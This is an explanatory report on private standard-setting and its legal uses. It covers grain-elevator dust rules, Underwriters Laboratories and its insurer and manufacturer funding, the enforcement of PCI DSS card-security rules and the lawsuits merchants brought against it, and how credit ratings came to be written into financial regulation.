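Cheit chose private organizations with good reputations and left out trade associations, so the results show roughly what the best private bodies could do. In the woodstove case, the private and federal standards barely overlap because the federal one covers only labeling.

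The federal standards were generally stricter and more likely to go too far. Agencies were more willing to set early deadlines, demand unproven technology and interfere with how managers ran their plants. The private bodies acted earlier and kept revising their standards, while agencies tended to step in after a disaster, write one standard and leave it unchanged.

Dust in a grain elevator explodes when it hangs thickly in the air and something ignites it. The first blast shakes loose the dust on walls and floors, and a layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to feed much larger explosions. Operators can reduce the danger by removing the dust or by trying to eliminate every source of ignition. The private standard relied entirely on eliminating ignition sources, which spared operators the expense of controlling dust. But investigators often cannot find what ignited an explosion, and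 workers under time pressure make mistakes.

The fire protection association had its standard more than fifty years before OSHA considered writing one, and OSHA then took almost ten years to write it. Explosions killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987, 65 of them in 1977. Cheit judges the federal standard probably worth its cost, though the data are weak. He finds the private standard generally lax, but some of its technical provisions surprisingly strict, even unreasonably so. His explanation is that engineers decided the technical questions, but the industry's economic interests determined the outcome of the expensive one.

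The committees that wrote the private standards also lacked genuine consumer representatives, although federal proceedings did not necessarily do better. Fear of lawsuits seems to have made private bodies reluctant to address the ways consumers misuse products, and led them to keep some provisions vague or move them to an appendix. The fire protection association had insurers among its members, but that was not enough to produce a strict rule when the industry strongly resisted one.

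### Why insurers wanted accurate tests

Insurers had good reason to want UL's findings to be accurate. They paid for the fires if UL passed a dangerous fuse, and they had less to insure if it failed safe products, because wiring became expensive and fewer people built. Earley quotes a speaker at the 1896 conference who warned that standards set too high would stagnate the business until there was "no money to pay insurance premiums."

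Insurers could also find out when they were wrong, because fires were frequent enough to expose a bad product quickly. The Factory Mutual companies reported electrical fires in 23 of 65 mills they insured in New England. If an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, half with one type of fuse and half with another, and the first type causes a fire in one building in 100 each year, the insurer pays for about 50 fires a year in that group. If the second type doubles the risk, it pays for about 100 in the other group, and the difference is clear within a year. But if the first type causes a fire in only one building in 100,000 each year, and the second still doubles the risk, the insurer can expect one fire every 20 years in the first group and one every 10 years in the second. It could wait decades without learning which fuse was worse. Anyone insuring AI labs against rare catastrophes would face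 the same problem.

The argument is weaker once insurers know how often a product causes fires, because they can then raise premiums to cover the cost and lose little by tolerating the product. Their interest in testing was probably strongest in the 1890s, when they paid for the laboratory, because electricity was new and they had no record of fires on which to base premiums.

The incentive covered only the harms that insurers paid for. UL's first test correctly found asbestos paper fireproof. According to UL's own history, its work and the National Board's helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos later killed people who had inhaled it, but fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so the arrangement gave UL's sponsors no reason to look for it.

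### After manufacturers began to pay

In 1917 UL separated financially from the National Board and began to support itself on manufacturers' fees, though Wernick dates the end of insurers' direct support to 1916. The obvious objection is that a laboratory funded by the companies it judges has a reason to please them.

The National Board and UL had both wanted some distance from each other. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board feared that disputes over UL's findings would drag the insurers into lawsuits. Merrill objected to press notices suggesting that the insurers made large annual contributions, because insurers' money had already helped make some outsiders suspect UL of serving the National Board's agenda.

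UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, so it gained nothing directly by passing one. A manufacturer whose product failed could take its business elsewhere, but for decades it had few alternatives. Insurers also kept much of their influence over UL. Alphonso Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired its board from 1921 to 1938, and underwriters still sat on the councils that reviewed its findings. Most importantly, manufacturers wanted the label because insurers and inspectors trusted it, so the label would soon have lost value if UL had become lenient. These incentives are good reasons to think UL stayed strict, but they don't show that it did. The 50 percent failure rate can't show it either, because it dates from 1916, before manufacturers were paying for everything.

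The 1988 program made the objection stronger, because manufacturers could now choose among laboratories and might prefer a lenient one. OSHA is supposed to prevent this. It inspects laboratories on site, and in 2002 it approved only 64 of the 142 additional test standards that UL had asked to use. It withdrew recognition from one laboratory in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). Compliance Engineering credits competition with lower prices and shorter waits, but neither is evidence about safety.

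UL reincorporated as a nonprofit in 1936, but a federal court ruled in 1943 that testing for public safety was a business, not a charity. The tax authorities accepted its nonprofit status in 1954. In 2012 UL moved its testing work into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. A separate nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards and kept a majority of the shares at the listing. It therefore profits, as do outside investors, when manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test products against those standards.

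## Binding by contract: card security rules (PCI DSS)

Card companies reach merchants through the merchants' contracts with banks, much as the Factory Mutual insurers reached electricians through the mill owners' contracts. Visa has contracts with the banks but none with the restaurants or shoe stores themselves.

### From Visa's program to a common standard

In 1999, as online shopping spread, several card companies announced they were developing security programs for businesses that handled their cards, according to van Oosten's *The History of PCI Security*. Visa introduced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 2000, according to van Oosten, or in 2001, according to Graves (2008) in *Minnesota's PCI Law*. MasterCard, Discover and the Japanese company JCB ran their own programs, so a store that took all four cards could have to follow four sets of rules for the same computers.

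Visa Inc. and Visa Europe drafted version 1.0 of PCI DSS, which replaced the card brands' separate security programs. They based it on Visa's existing programs and released it under Visa's name in December 2004. MasterCard and the other card brands worked on later revisions. In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has owned the standard ever since. The council gave Visa's competitors a say in the text, and Visa no longer had to ask their customers to follow a document with its name on it.

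The most extensive revision, version 4.0, appeared in March 2022 and became mandatory on March 31, 2024. A minor revision, 4.0.1, replaced it at the end of that year. Merchants do not negotiate each new version, because their contracts commit them to card company rules that can change after they sign.

### The chain of contracts

A Visa or MasterCard payment usually involves two banks. The issuer gives the customer a card, and the acquirer handles card sales for the merchant, often through a processor such as Elavon. Each bank's contract with the card company requires the bank to follow the company's operating rules and PCI DSS. The acquirer's contract with the merchant passes on the same duties and makes the merchant cover any penalty the acquirer incurs. The issuer and the merchant usually have no contract with each other.

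| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The PCI Security Standards Council |
| Enforcing it and setting penalties | Each card company, through its own program |
| Collecting proof from merchants | The merchant's bank |
| Assessing compliance | An outside assessor for the largest merchants; most others assess themselves |
| Investigating a suspected theft | A forensic firm from a list the card companies approve |

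This division makes it hard for a merchant to dispute a penalty, because the card company deals only with the bank, and the bank can reply that it is passing on a charge it had to pay. Under the rules on Visa's *PCI DSS compliance* page, a bank "must not represent that Visa has imposed any assessment" on a merchant. That is legally accurate, since Visa charges the bank, but the merchant still ends up paying. The parties are also less separate than the table suggests, because the card companies that set the penalties also founded the council.

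A card company can also bar a firm from handling its cards. CardSystems, which processed payments for merchants, suffered a breach in 2005 that may have exposed up to 40 million cards. According to Graves, it lost its contract with Visa and filed for bankruptcy in 2006.

### A ban on keeping card data

PCI DSS is much more specific than most security rules. US federal rules for financial firms require "appropriate" safeguards, while PCI DSS prescribes network configurations and yearly tests in which someone tries to break in. One of its clearest requirements is that once the bank has approved a sale, the merchant must not keep the data that prove a card is genuine, even in encrypted form. These data are the full contents of the magnetic stripe, the short security code and the data used to verify a PIN. A thief who has them can make a working copy of the card.

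An assessor can check this by searching places where such data tend to accumulate, such as transaction logs and databases. The firm's size determines who does the searching. Visa requires larger companies that process card data for others to have an on-site assessment every year and to submit a statement signed by both the company and the assessor. Smaller ones may sign a self-assessment questionnaire instead. Merchants follow a similar scale based on their number of transactions. In product-standards terms, the questionnaire is a supplier's declaration, not a certification. Even an outside assessor works for the firm it assesses, much as UL worked for manufacturers after 1917.

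A merchant can break this rule without knowing it. Visa found that some payment software stored the forbidden data by design, and in January 2008 it began requiring banks to keep their merchants from using such software. Visa also warns banks about software it knows to be vulnerable, but a restaurant owner who bought a cash register system years earlier depends on the bank to pass the warning on.

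### What happens after a breach

Thieves rarely announce where they got the card numbers, so the process usually starts with fraud somewhere else:

1. The card companies look for a merchant that all the misused cards have in common.
2. They notify that merchant's bank, and the merchant has to hire an approved forensic firm to examine its systems.
3. They charge the bank a fine for breaking the rules, a larger sum to reimburse the issuers, or both.
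4. The bank or processor recovers the money from the merchant, often by holding back the proceeds of its card sales.

After a breach, card issuers receive the reimbursement but not the fine. Thieves took card data from the retail chain BJ's Wholesale Club, which had kept full magnetic stripe data. Visa made the chain's bank pay the issuers more than $870,000. It also fined the bank $555,000, none of which went to the issuers, according to Graves.

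### Merchants who fought the charges

In March 2008, Visa told the bank that a breach at Cisero's, the Utah restaurant, had exposed more than 8,000 card accounts, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach*. The card companies said the restaurant's sales system had stored unencrypted card data and put the resulting fraud at $1.26 million. The owners told KSL, a Utah broadcaster, that two reviews by approved specialists had found no evidence of a breach, yet Visa fined them $5,000 and further fines from both companies came to $60,000.

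US Bank and Elavon sued the restaurant, Cisero's, in 2010 for the penalties they had not yet collected. An account quoted by Schneier (2012), in *PCI Lawsuit*, called the restaurant's counterclaim the first known challenge to the heart of the PCI system. The restaurant's lawyers argued that the bank should have warned it about known defects in its sales system and told it how to appeal. In September 2012 the judge let Cisero's amend the counterclaim to set out these duties more precisely, according to The Green Sheet. The ruling let the argument proceed but did not decide whether the fines were valid.

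The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A system can store forbidden data without anyone stealing it, so Visa could be right about the violation even if the forensic reviews were right about the theft. The violation might justify the $5,000 fine but would not justify making the restaurant pay for fraud that began elsewhere.

Genesco, which owns more than 2,400 shoe and hat stores, had the money for a longer legal fight. From December 2009 to December 2010, hackers used software to copy card data as it traveled from Genesco's stores to its two banks. Visa first charged each bank $5,000, then added assessments that brought the total to $13.3 million, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. The banks recovered the money from Genesco.

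Genesco sued Visa in March 2013. It argued that it had complied with PCI DSS, which did not require encryption at the point where the hackers copied the data, and that Visa had not shown that the charges reflected any actual loss. Genesco had no contract with Visa, so it obtained Wells Fargo's claims against Visa and also sued under California's unfair competition law. Selby (2013), in *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*, reports that the court let all the challenged claims proceed and held that Genesco did not need a direct relationship with Visa.

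The two companies settled in May 2016, and Genesco recorded a $9.0 million gain from the settlement, about two-thirds of the disputed sum. The case therefore ended without a final ruling on whether Visa's assessments were lawful.

The clearest win for a merchant was against its payment processor. Malware attacks hit Spec's, a chain of Texas liquor stores, in 2012 and 2013. Card issuers replaced customers' cards and sought the cost from the acquiring bank, which sought it from the processor, First Data. First Data then withheld money it owed Spec's for card sales. On June 7, 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for Spec's, according to Willkie's *Sixth circuit holds that retailer is not liable for reimbursement costs* (2019). Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* adds that the court treated Spec's failure to comply with PCI DSS as a minor breach of the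 contract, and First Data's withholding of the money as the first serious breach.

Haynes and Boone (2019), the law firm that represented Spec's, said the ruling set important limits on what merchants owe after a breach. The ruling probably matters less than the firm suggested, because the result depended on the wording of one contract. A processor that lost such a case could rewrite its agreement to explicitly cover card company assessments, and most small merchants would sign it.

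### Minnesota and Nevada make the rules law

The contracts gave issuers less protection than they wanted. After the BJ's breach, a Pennsylvania credit union replaced more than 20,000 cards and sued BJ's and its bank for the cost, but lost every claim. Visa's rules at the time let issuers recover fraud losses but not the cost of replacing cards, and the credit union had no contract with BJ's.

In May 2007, Minnesota's legislature copied one requirement of PCI DSS into a statute. The law bars businesses from keeping full magnetic stripe data, security codes or PIN verification data after a sale is approved, or for more than 48 hours after approval if the sale was a debit transaction that used a PIN. If a business breaks the rule and suffers a breach, banks and credit unions can sue it for the cost of replacing cards, closing accounts and refunding customers. An early version of the bill would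 have let anyone injured by a violation sue, but a committee removed that clause, so consumers gained no right to sue under the law.

Although Minnesota copied text from PCI DSS, the law and the standard could treat the same merchant differently. Graves notes that a merchant might escape liability under the Minnesota law by encrypting the data, an exception PCI DSS does not allow. A merchant might also satisfy PCI DSS by using approved substitute measures and still break the law. The council can revise its standard at any time, while Minnesota has to amend its law, so the two texts were likely to diverge further.

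Nevada avoided that problem in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. Like the building codes that cite UL, the law made a private document compulsory by reference, but it also covered future versions. Under the law, a compliant business is not liable for damages after a breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it, a protection that merchants' card contracts had not offered.

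Critics object that private companies can now change the law. The blog Counterinterference argued that Nevada had in effect ceded legislative authority to a group of companies whose interests might not match the law's goals. Graves had made a similar case against a 2007 Texas bill that would have let the council make any condition a legal duty by adding it to the standard. The bill died in a Senate committee. The objection seems stronger against Nevada's law than Minnesota's, although the card companies could already impose the same conditions by contract on any merchant that wanted to take cards.

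### Who pays for fraud

Merchants argue that the arrangement moves the cost of fraud from banks to them. In the BJ's case the cost did move, since issuers recovered $870,000 that they would otherwise have lost. Merchants can also say that the card companies, not they, chose a card whose stripe a thief can copy, and that the same companies decide who is at fault. NACS's *Eatery Fights Credit Card Fines in Court* (2012), an article from the convenience store association, repeated the complaint of Cisero's owners that card companies took money from merchants without proof of fault.

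Under a separate rule, the card companies moved liability for certain kinds of fraud from banks to merchants in 2015. Merchants sued, claiming that the companies had conspired to make the change, and Visa and Mastercard agreed to pay a combined $199.5 million, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*.

The opposing argument is that costs should fall on whoever can prevent the loss. Graves makes this argument about consumers, who bear the risk of data theft but cannot protect the data. The business that holds the data can, but may have no financial reason to. Issuers are in a similar position to consumers. The Pennsylvania credit union could not have inspected BJ's computers, and BJ's had kept data that Visa's rules had banned merchants from keeping since 1993.

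The reply justifies charging a merchant that caused a loss for roughly the amount of the loss. It is a much weaker justification for a charge that the card company calculates itself and the bank collects before anyone independent has heard the merchant's side. Cisero's and Genesco were complaining about this second kind of charge.

### How many firms comply

The history of the storage ban suggests that enforcement matters more than the wording of the rule. Merchants were still breaking the ban fourteen years after Visa introduced it. But by July 2007, after setting up its program and offering $20 million in incentives, Visa announced that 96 percent of large merchants no longer stored full stripe data. That figure relied on merchants' own reports and covered only one requirement. Only 19 percent of small merchants complied with PCI DSS as a whole in March 2007, according to a survey that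 Graves cites.

Many organizations do not fully comply. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, regularly publishes a compliance report written by van Oosten. The share of assessed organizations that met every requirement at an interim check was 55.4 percent in 2016, 27.9 percent in 2019 and 43.4 percent in 2020.

One likely reason is that a merchant that breaks the rules without disclosing it usually pays only if thieves find the gap. Suppose a small restaurant has a one in 200 chance each year of a theft that the card companies trace to it, and would then owe $60,000. Its expected cost is $300 a year, which may well be less than it would spend on fixing its systems.

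The evidence that compliance prevents breaches is weak. Wilson and Roman, in *PCI DSS and card brands*, say that compliant firms are better defended against attacks, but their summary gives no data, and their co-author Ingrid Beierly helped develop Visa's original program. Still, many of the requirements are ordinary good practice, and attackers cannot steal stored stripe data from a merchant that keeps none.

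Finding that most breached firms were out of compliance would not settle the question, because investigators examine a breached firm far more closely than an assessor does on a routine visit. The standard has 12 groups of detailed requirements, so investigators are likely to find some violation. A firm that passed its last assessment can therefore fail after a breach without having changed anything. Genesco said it had met every requirement. If that is right, a company could follow the standard in full and still leave its customers' card data open to copying for a year.

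## Binding by reference in law: credit ratings

After Nevada wrote PCI DSS into its law, merchants could read the standard to learn what the law required. Financial regulators went further with credit ratings by attaching legal consequences to a private firm's opinion of each borrower, which the firm can change at any time.

A credit rating is a judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. The borrower is usually a company or government that has issued bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. Rating agencies publish their judgments as letter grades. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and so on down to D. Bonds graded BBB- or higher count as "investment grade," and investors call the rest high-yield or junk bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024).

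Mennillo and Sinclair, in *A hard nut to crack*, describe credit ratings as products of deliberation, in which nobody can separate the calculation from the judgment afterward. An outsider cannot reproduce a rating by rerunning a formula. Because defaults are rare, checking whether a rating was right may take years and hundreds of bonds.

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads. Poor's Publishing followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged to form S&P in 1941. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, the firms sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals. No one was required to buy the manuals or follow the ratings.

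### Trustees and the prudent man

Trustees, who invest money on behalf of others, had a legal reason to care about the manuals before banks did. If the investments lost money, the beneficiaries could sue, and a court had to decide whether the trustee had been careless. The American test came from *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 case that held that trustees should "observe how men of prudence manage their own affairs." To apply it, a judge needed evidence of what prudent investors did.

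Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, searched American court reports from 1900 to 1940 and found a few dozen cases in which judges used rating agencies' publications as evidence. The number rose sharply in the 1920s, before federal bank rules mentioned ratings. In a 1918 case, a trustee testified that the Poor's and Moody's manuals were the best publications, but could not say whether he had consulted them before or after buying the bonds. The judge found that the trustees had not shown the diligence of prudent men. In a 1922 case, a trustee had bought bonds at about 98 that had since fallen to the low 70s. The judge quoted the A grade that Moody's had given them the year before the purchase.

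Some lower courts refused to admit the manuals, but higher courts overruled those decisions. Connecticut's highest court ordered a new trial in 1925, partly because the trial court had excluded the manuals. It reasoned that judges would deserve ridicule if they ignored sources that everyone else relied on.

The judges accepted the rating manuals because bankers and brokers used them, without endorsing the grades themselves. Flandreau and Sławatyniec call the result a "legal license." A trustee who lost money on a bond graded A could show the court the manual, while one who lost money on an unrated bond of equal quality had to defend a personal judgment. Trustees therefore had reason to want a good grade even on a bond they doubted. They also bought the manuals, so an agency that graded generously would have been giving its own customers legal protection.

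The court records are weaker evidence that judges relied on Moody's letter grades than that they relied on its manuals. The largest group of cases was tax and corporate disputes, in which the court often wanted only a past price or a fact about a company. Those cases show that judges trusted Moody's as a reference book. Only some of the trustee cases show that a letter grade helped the court decide whether someone had invested prudently.

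### Bank rules in the Depression

By the summer of 1931 bond prices were falling so fast that banks could become insolvent on paper by valuing their bonds at market prices. On September 11 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, announced that banks could keep US government, state and municipal bonds on their books at face value, along with any other bond in a rating agency's top four grades. They had to value lower-graded bonds at market prices.

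Suppose a bank held 1,000 bonds with a face value of $1,000 each, and the bonds now traded at $700. If the bonds were rated BBB, the bank reported no loss. If they were rated BB, one step lower, it reported a loss of $300,000, even though the market price was the same.

The Comptroller had sent the instruction to bank examiners two weeks before announcing it. It listed the top grades of four agencies but did not explain how to use a rating, which Flandreau and Sławatyniec take as evidence that examiners already knew how.

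In 1936 the Comptroller went beyond bookkeeping rules and barred banks from buying "speculative" securities, as determined by "recognized rating manuals," which in practice meant the manuals of the same four firms. *The New York Times* reported the rule under the headline "Bankers Deplore Bond Rating Rule." State insurance regulators soon tied the amount of capital an insurer needed to the ratings of its bonds.

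When the prohibition began to apply to savings institutions in 1989, they had to sell large holdings of junk bonds, and the market for those bonds slumped, according to the Mercatus Center.

Regulators turned to the agencies largely because the agencies seemed free of the conflicts of interest that affected other financial firms. In *Ratings Performance Regulation and the Great Depression*, Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer studied ratings of foreign government bonds and concluded that better forecasting of defaults could not explain the agencies' rise. Investors still paid for ratings in the 1930s, but by the time the next major rule appeared, in 1975, the agencies had begun to charge the issuers whose bonds they rated.

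### How ratings entered the SEC's capital rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, issued the 1975 rule for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Customers can lose money when a broker-dealer fails, so since 1942 the SEC had limited a firm's debts to 20 times its net capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes. The SEC counted some assets at less than full value, a reduction known as a haircut. A 10 percent haircut on $10 million in bonds lowers a firm's net capital by $1 million. Under the 15-to-1 limit that the SEC later proposed, this would lower the firm's maximum debt by $15 million.

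For three decades the SEC set haircuts without using ratings. But it exempted members of the main stock exchanges, which had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange required its members to base haircuts on grades from "any of the nationally known statistical services."

The archival study *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (*Business History Review*, 2021) traces how the exchange's approach became federal law. In the late 1960s more than a hundred broker-dealers, most of them small, ceased to exist as independent firms because they could not afford the staff and technology to handle the growth in trading. The exchange's fund for customers of bankrupt members nearly ran out in 1970. The SEC announced in August 1971 that it was considering a stricter capital rule, and at the end of 1972 it published a detailed draft that covered every broker-dealer but did not mention rating agencies.

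Brokers and their lawyers suggested that the SEC use credit ratings. During the 90-day comment period, the SEC received 151 letters, of which 13 mentioned the rating agencies and nine recommended making ratings mandatory. The brokers' trade association, the National Association of Securities Dealers, asked the SEC to follow the New York exchange. The law firm Davis Polk suggested lower capital charges for commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, if the issuer had satisfactory ratings. Another law firm, Mudge Rose, told the SEC that the major commercial paper dealers it represented found ratings desirable but would not ask for them, because "regulatory philosophy" might rule them out. Lee Pickard, the SEC official who received most of the letters, had come to the SEC from Mudge Rose.

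Several smaller brokers wrote to oppose the whole proposal, which they expected to drive them out of business. Their complaint was mainly about cost, and ratings were a minor part of the dispute.

Some SEC staff did not want ratings in the rule. Marc Berman, of the division drafting it, told a colleague in Atlanta that the division preferred to value commercial paper at its current market price. The staff had a recent reason to distrust the rating agencies. The railroad Penn Central had gone bankrupt in 1970, and an SEC investigation published in 1972 found that the arm of Moody's that rated commercial paper had kept the railroad at "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy. The raters had known for months that the railroad was in trouble. They told Goldman Sachs but not the public, and Goldman then sold its Penn Central paper faster.

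In September 1973, Pickard said the staff were "still not certain" whether the rule would require ratings. Requiring them would mean giving up the SEC's tradition of never commenting on a security.

That November the SEC published a new draft that did require ratings, from "at least one of the nationally recognized statistical rating organizations." A Chicago broker asked the SEC to name the firms and suggested Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The law firm Sullivan and Cromwell warned that the rule would discourage trading in foreign government bonds, because few of them had ratings. The SEC acted on neither letter. The final rule of June 26, 1975, required ratings from two approved agencies instead of one, but did not name any agency or explain how one could be approved.

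The SEC gave the names on March 18, 1976, six months after the rule took effect, in a "no-action" letter to the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They were the three that the Chicago broker had suggested. In a no-action letter, the staff tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement against it for particular conduct.

Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed that federal rules now required firms to use the agencies' ratings. New York City's financial crisis in the fall of 1975 embarrassed the agencies, which had rated the city's debt highly until shortly before, but no speaker mentioned the requirement at a congressional hearing on the agencies in June 1976. In 1977 SEC officials criticized Moody's and S&P over New York but did not propose reviewing their approved status.

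The economist Lawrence White, in *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry* (2007), explains the vague phrase as a defense against fraud. Without a limit, a bogus agency could sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, and brokers could use them to reduce their haircuts. The worry was reasonable, but White did not work from the SEC's files. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* offers two other explanations. Officials may have preferred an ambiguous rule because it left them more power, or they may have needed a method quickly and copied one that other regulators already used. The second explanation seems to fit the letters better, since the idea came from outside the SEC and the wording closely resembles the New York exchange's.

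### What a better grade is worth

Capital rules for banks work on the same principle as haircuts. They set how much of each investment a bank must fund with its shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowed money. Before the 2008 crisis, according to the Mercatus Center, banks needed capital equal to 1.6 percent of the value of a privately issued mortgage security graded AA or better, and 4 percent for one with a lower grade.

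A bank might hold a $100 million security when its shareholders expect 12 percent a year on their money and it can borrow at 5 percent.

| | Graded AA | Graded A |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money required | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| Borrowed money | $98.4 million | $96 million |
| Yearly cost of shareholders' money | $192,000 | $480,000 |
| Yearly cost of borrowed money | $4,920,000 | $4,800,000 |
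| Total yearly cost of holding the security | $5,112,000 | $5,280,000 |

An AA grade saves the bank $168,000 a year, so the bank can accept an interest rate up to 0.168 percentage points lower and be no worse off. The issuer can therefore save up to $168,000 a year in interest, or $1.68 million over ten years. An issuer who expects that saving will be willing to pay an agency several hundred thousand dollars for the better grade.

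The borrowers behind the security are equally likely to repay in both columns. Investors would normally also accept a lower rate on a safer security, but the comparison leaves that out. Even a bank that privately considered the AA grade too generous would save the $168,000. The difference grows when capital is scarce, because $10 million of shareholders' money can support $625 million of the AA security but only $250 million of the A security.

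### The regulatory license argument

The law professor Frank Partnoy gave the name "regulatory license" to the value that a private judgment gains when rules require others to rely on it, whatever its accuracy. White makes a similar case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules forbid banks, insurers and brokers to buy bonds with poor grades, or make those bonds more expensive to hold.
2. These investors buy so many bonds that issuers cannot do without them, so issuers have to obtain ratings.
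3. Under the rules, only ratings from approved agencies count.
4. The SEC approves very few agencies.
5. An approved agency can therefore keep its customers and charge high fees even if its ratings become less accurate.

The history of the rules supports the first three steps, although the second is less true of issuers that sell mostly to unregulated buyers, such as hedge funds. The SEC's conduct is good evidence for the fourth, since it approved only four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, and mergers had brought the number of approved agencies back to three by 2000.

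The SEC never published a standard for approving rating agencies. An applicant might wait for years. If it succeeded, the SEC sent it a no-action letter, made no public announcement, and told it not to advertise its new status. In 2005 the SEC proposed a definition that required an agency to be generally accepted in the financial markets. White calls this a "Catch 22," because investors had little reason to notice an agency whose ratings did not yet count for regulatory purposes.

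Congress replaced this system in 2006 with a public registration process. The same law prohibited the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the government required reliance on ratings that it had little power to check. OSHA, by contrast, can withdraw its approval of a testing laboratory whose work is poor.

The conclusion in the fifth step is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what investors would have done without the rules. Moody's and S&P rated the energy company Enron investment grade until a few days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001, yet both kept their place in the market. Regulation could explain why customers stayed, but so could habit or the lack of a better alternative.

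### Whether the agencies already had their power

Flandreau and Sławatyniec object that the license argument gets the order of events wrong. Judges relied on the agencies before the Comptroller did, so the 1931 ruling confirmed a position the agencies already held. If the ruling had been valuable to the agencies, Moody's should have gained, but its stock kept falling until 1933, and by more than the market. They concede that this refutes only the crudest version of the argument.

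They also think the agencies can do harm. In their account, courts had already created much the same incentives as the later rules, because a rating protected an investor from blame whether or not it was accurate. That partly supports Partnoy, since it suggests that any official reliance on a private judgment can create these incentives.

The economic historian Richard Sylla sees much less of a problem. In his view, ratings grew because investors needed help judging distant borrowers in a large and complex bond market. He considers the SEC's approval of particular agencies in the 1970s a minor detail and finds the usual criticism of the agencies too cynical. The agencies had only a handful of analysts at first, but by 1995 S&P employed 800 and Moody's 560. This growth is weak evidence for either side, because it followed the switch to charging issuers, and a firm with a captive market could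 also hire more analysts.

Market share before 1975 is better evidence for Sylla. A 1974 report by the municipal finance expert John Petersen found that around 1970, Moody's and S&P had both rated 60 percent of bonds by value, while Moody's alone had rated 35 percent and S&P alone 5 percent. Moody's grades covered about 95 percent of the market before the SEC wrote its rule. But bank regulators had been requiring ratings since the 1930s, so the market Petersen measured was already regulated.

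Mennillo and Sinclair argue that concentration is part of how credit rating works. A grade is useful because everyone refers to the judgments of the same few agencies, and with hundreds of agencies a company's rating would not settle how creditworthy it is. This resembles the network effects behind Internet protocols. If they are right, opening the market to more agencies will do little to weaken the largest ones, and the reputation that protects those agencies need not reflect a good record.

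### A test using a fourth agency

The dispute is difficult to settle from history because the agencies gained reputation and legal status together. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) examines a case in which only an agency's legal status changed. In February 2003 the SEC approved Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian firm, as the fourth agency whose ratings counted under federal rules. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings of many companies, so the approval should have had no effect if ratings matter only as information.

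After the approval, bond yields (the returns investors demand) moved toward the levels implied by the DBRS ratings, mainly for companies that DBRS rated higher than the other approved agencies did. For each notch higher, such as A+ instead of A, a company's cost of debt fell by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points), or $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

After the SEC approved DBRS, the agency's high ratings reduced yields more than its low ratings raised them. Capital rules can explain the difference. Suppose a rule counts the lower of two ratings but the middle one of three, and a bond is rated BBB- and BB+. With two ratings, it counts as junk. A third rating of BBB makes BBB- the middle rating, and the bond becomes investment grade. A third rating of B leaves BB+ in the middle, so the bond still counts as junk. If approval had simply made investors trust DBRS more, by showing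 that the SEC took it seriously, low ratings should have raised yields about as much as high ratings reduced them.

The result is good evidence that a regulatory license exists and that companies pay less to borrow because of it. It does not show that the license made the big agencies careless, or that they would have lost their customers without it. DBRS was also a new entrant, so approval may have been worth more or less to it than to Moody's.

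Companies also adjust their plans to the agencies' methods. Kisgen (2018) found that after Moody's changed its rating methodology in 2006, the most affected firms changed how they raised money and invested. Regulation is only one possible reason, since many loans and bonds have clauses that take effect if a rating falls.

### After Congress removed ratings from federal rules

Credit rating agencies had given top grades to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act directed federal agencies to remove references to approved agencies' ratings from their regulations and to adopt other measures of risk. Most have done so, according to the Congressional Research Service.

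Ratings were hard to replace. Market prices can collapse in a panic, which is why the Comptroller turned to ratings in 1931. Banks' own risk models let them influence their capital requirements. The Mercatus Center had proposed letting each institution choose a replacement and persuade its regulator that its bonds were safe. A large bank could probably do that, but a small one might buy a rating instead.

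Congress also tried to make the agencies legally responsible for their ratings. The agencies had long argued that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment, and securities law had exempted them from the liability that accountants face for errors in the documents companies file when they sell securities. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption. The three largest agencies then refused to let issuers print their ratings in the filings for asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out of a pool of loans. That market could not operate without the ratings, so the refusal threatened to shut it down. The SEC responded with no-action letters that lifted the new liability for those ratings, and the letters were still in effect in 2024.

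Ratings also returned to federal policy in early 2020, when the Federal Reserve created emergency lending programs for companies during the COVID-19 pandemic and needed a quick test of who could borrow. It required borrowers to have an investment-grade rating from a "major" approved agency.

Dodd-Frank's instruction did not cover state rules or private contracts. California's public employee pension fund, the largest in the country, accepts ratings only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs, according to Open Banker, which favors opening the market to smaller agencies. A company seeking money from those programs needs a rating from one of the three, even though no federal rule requires one.

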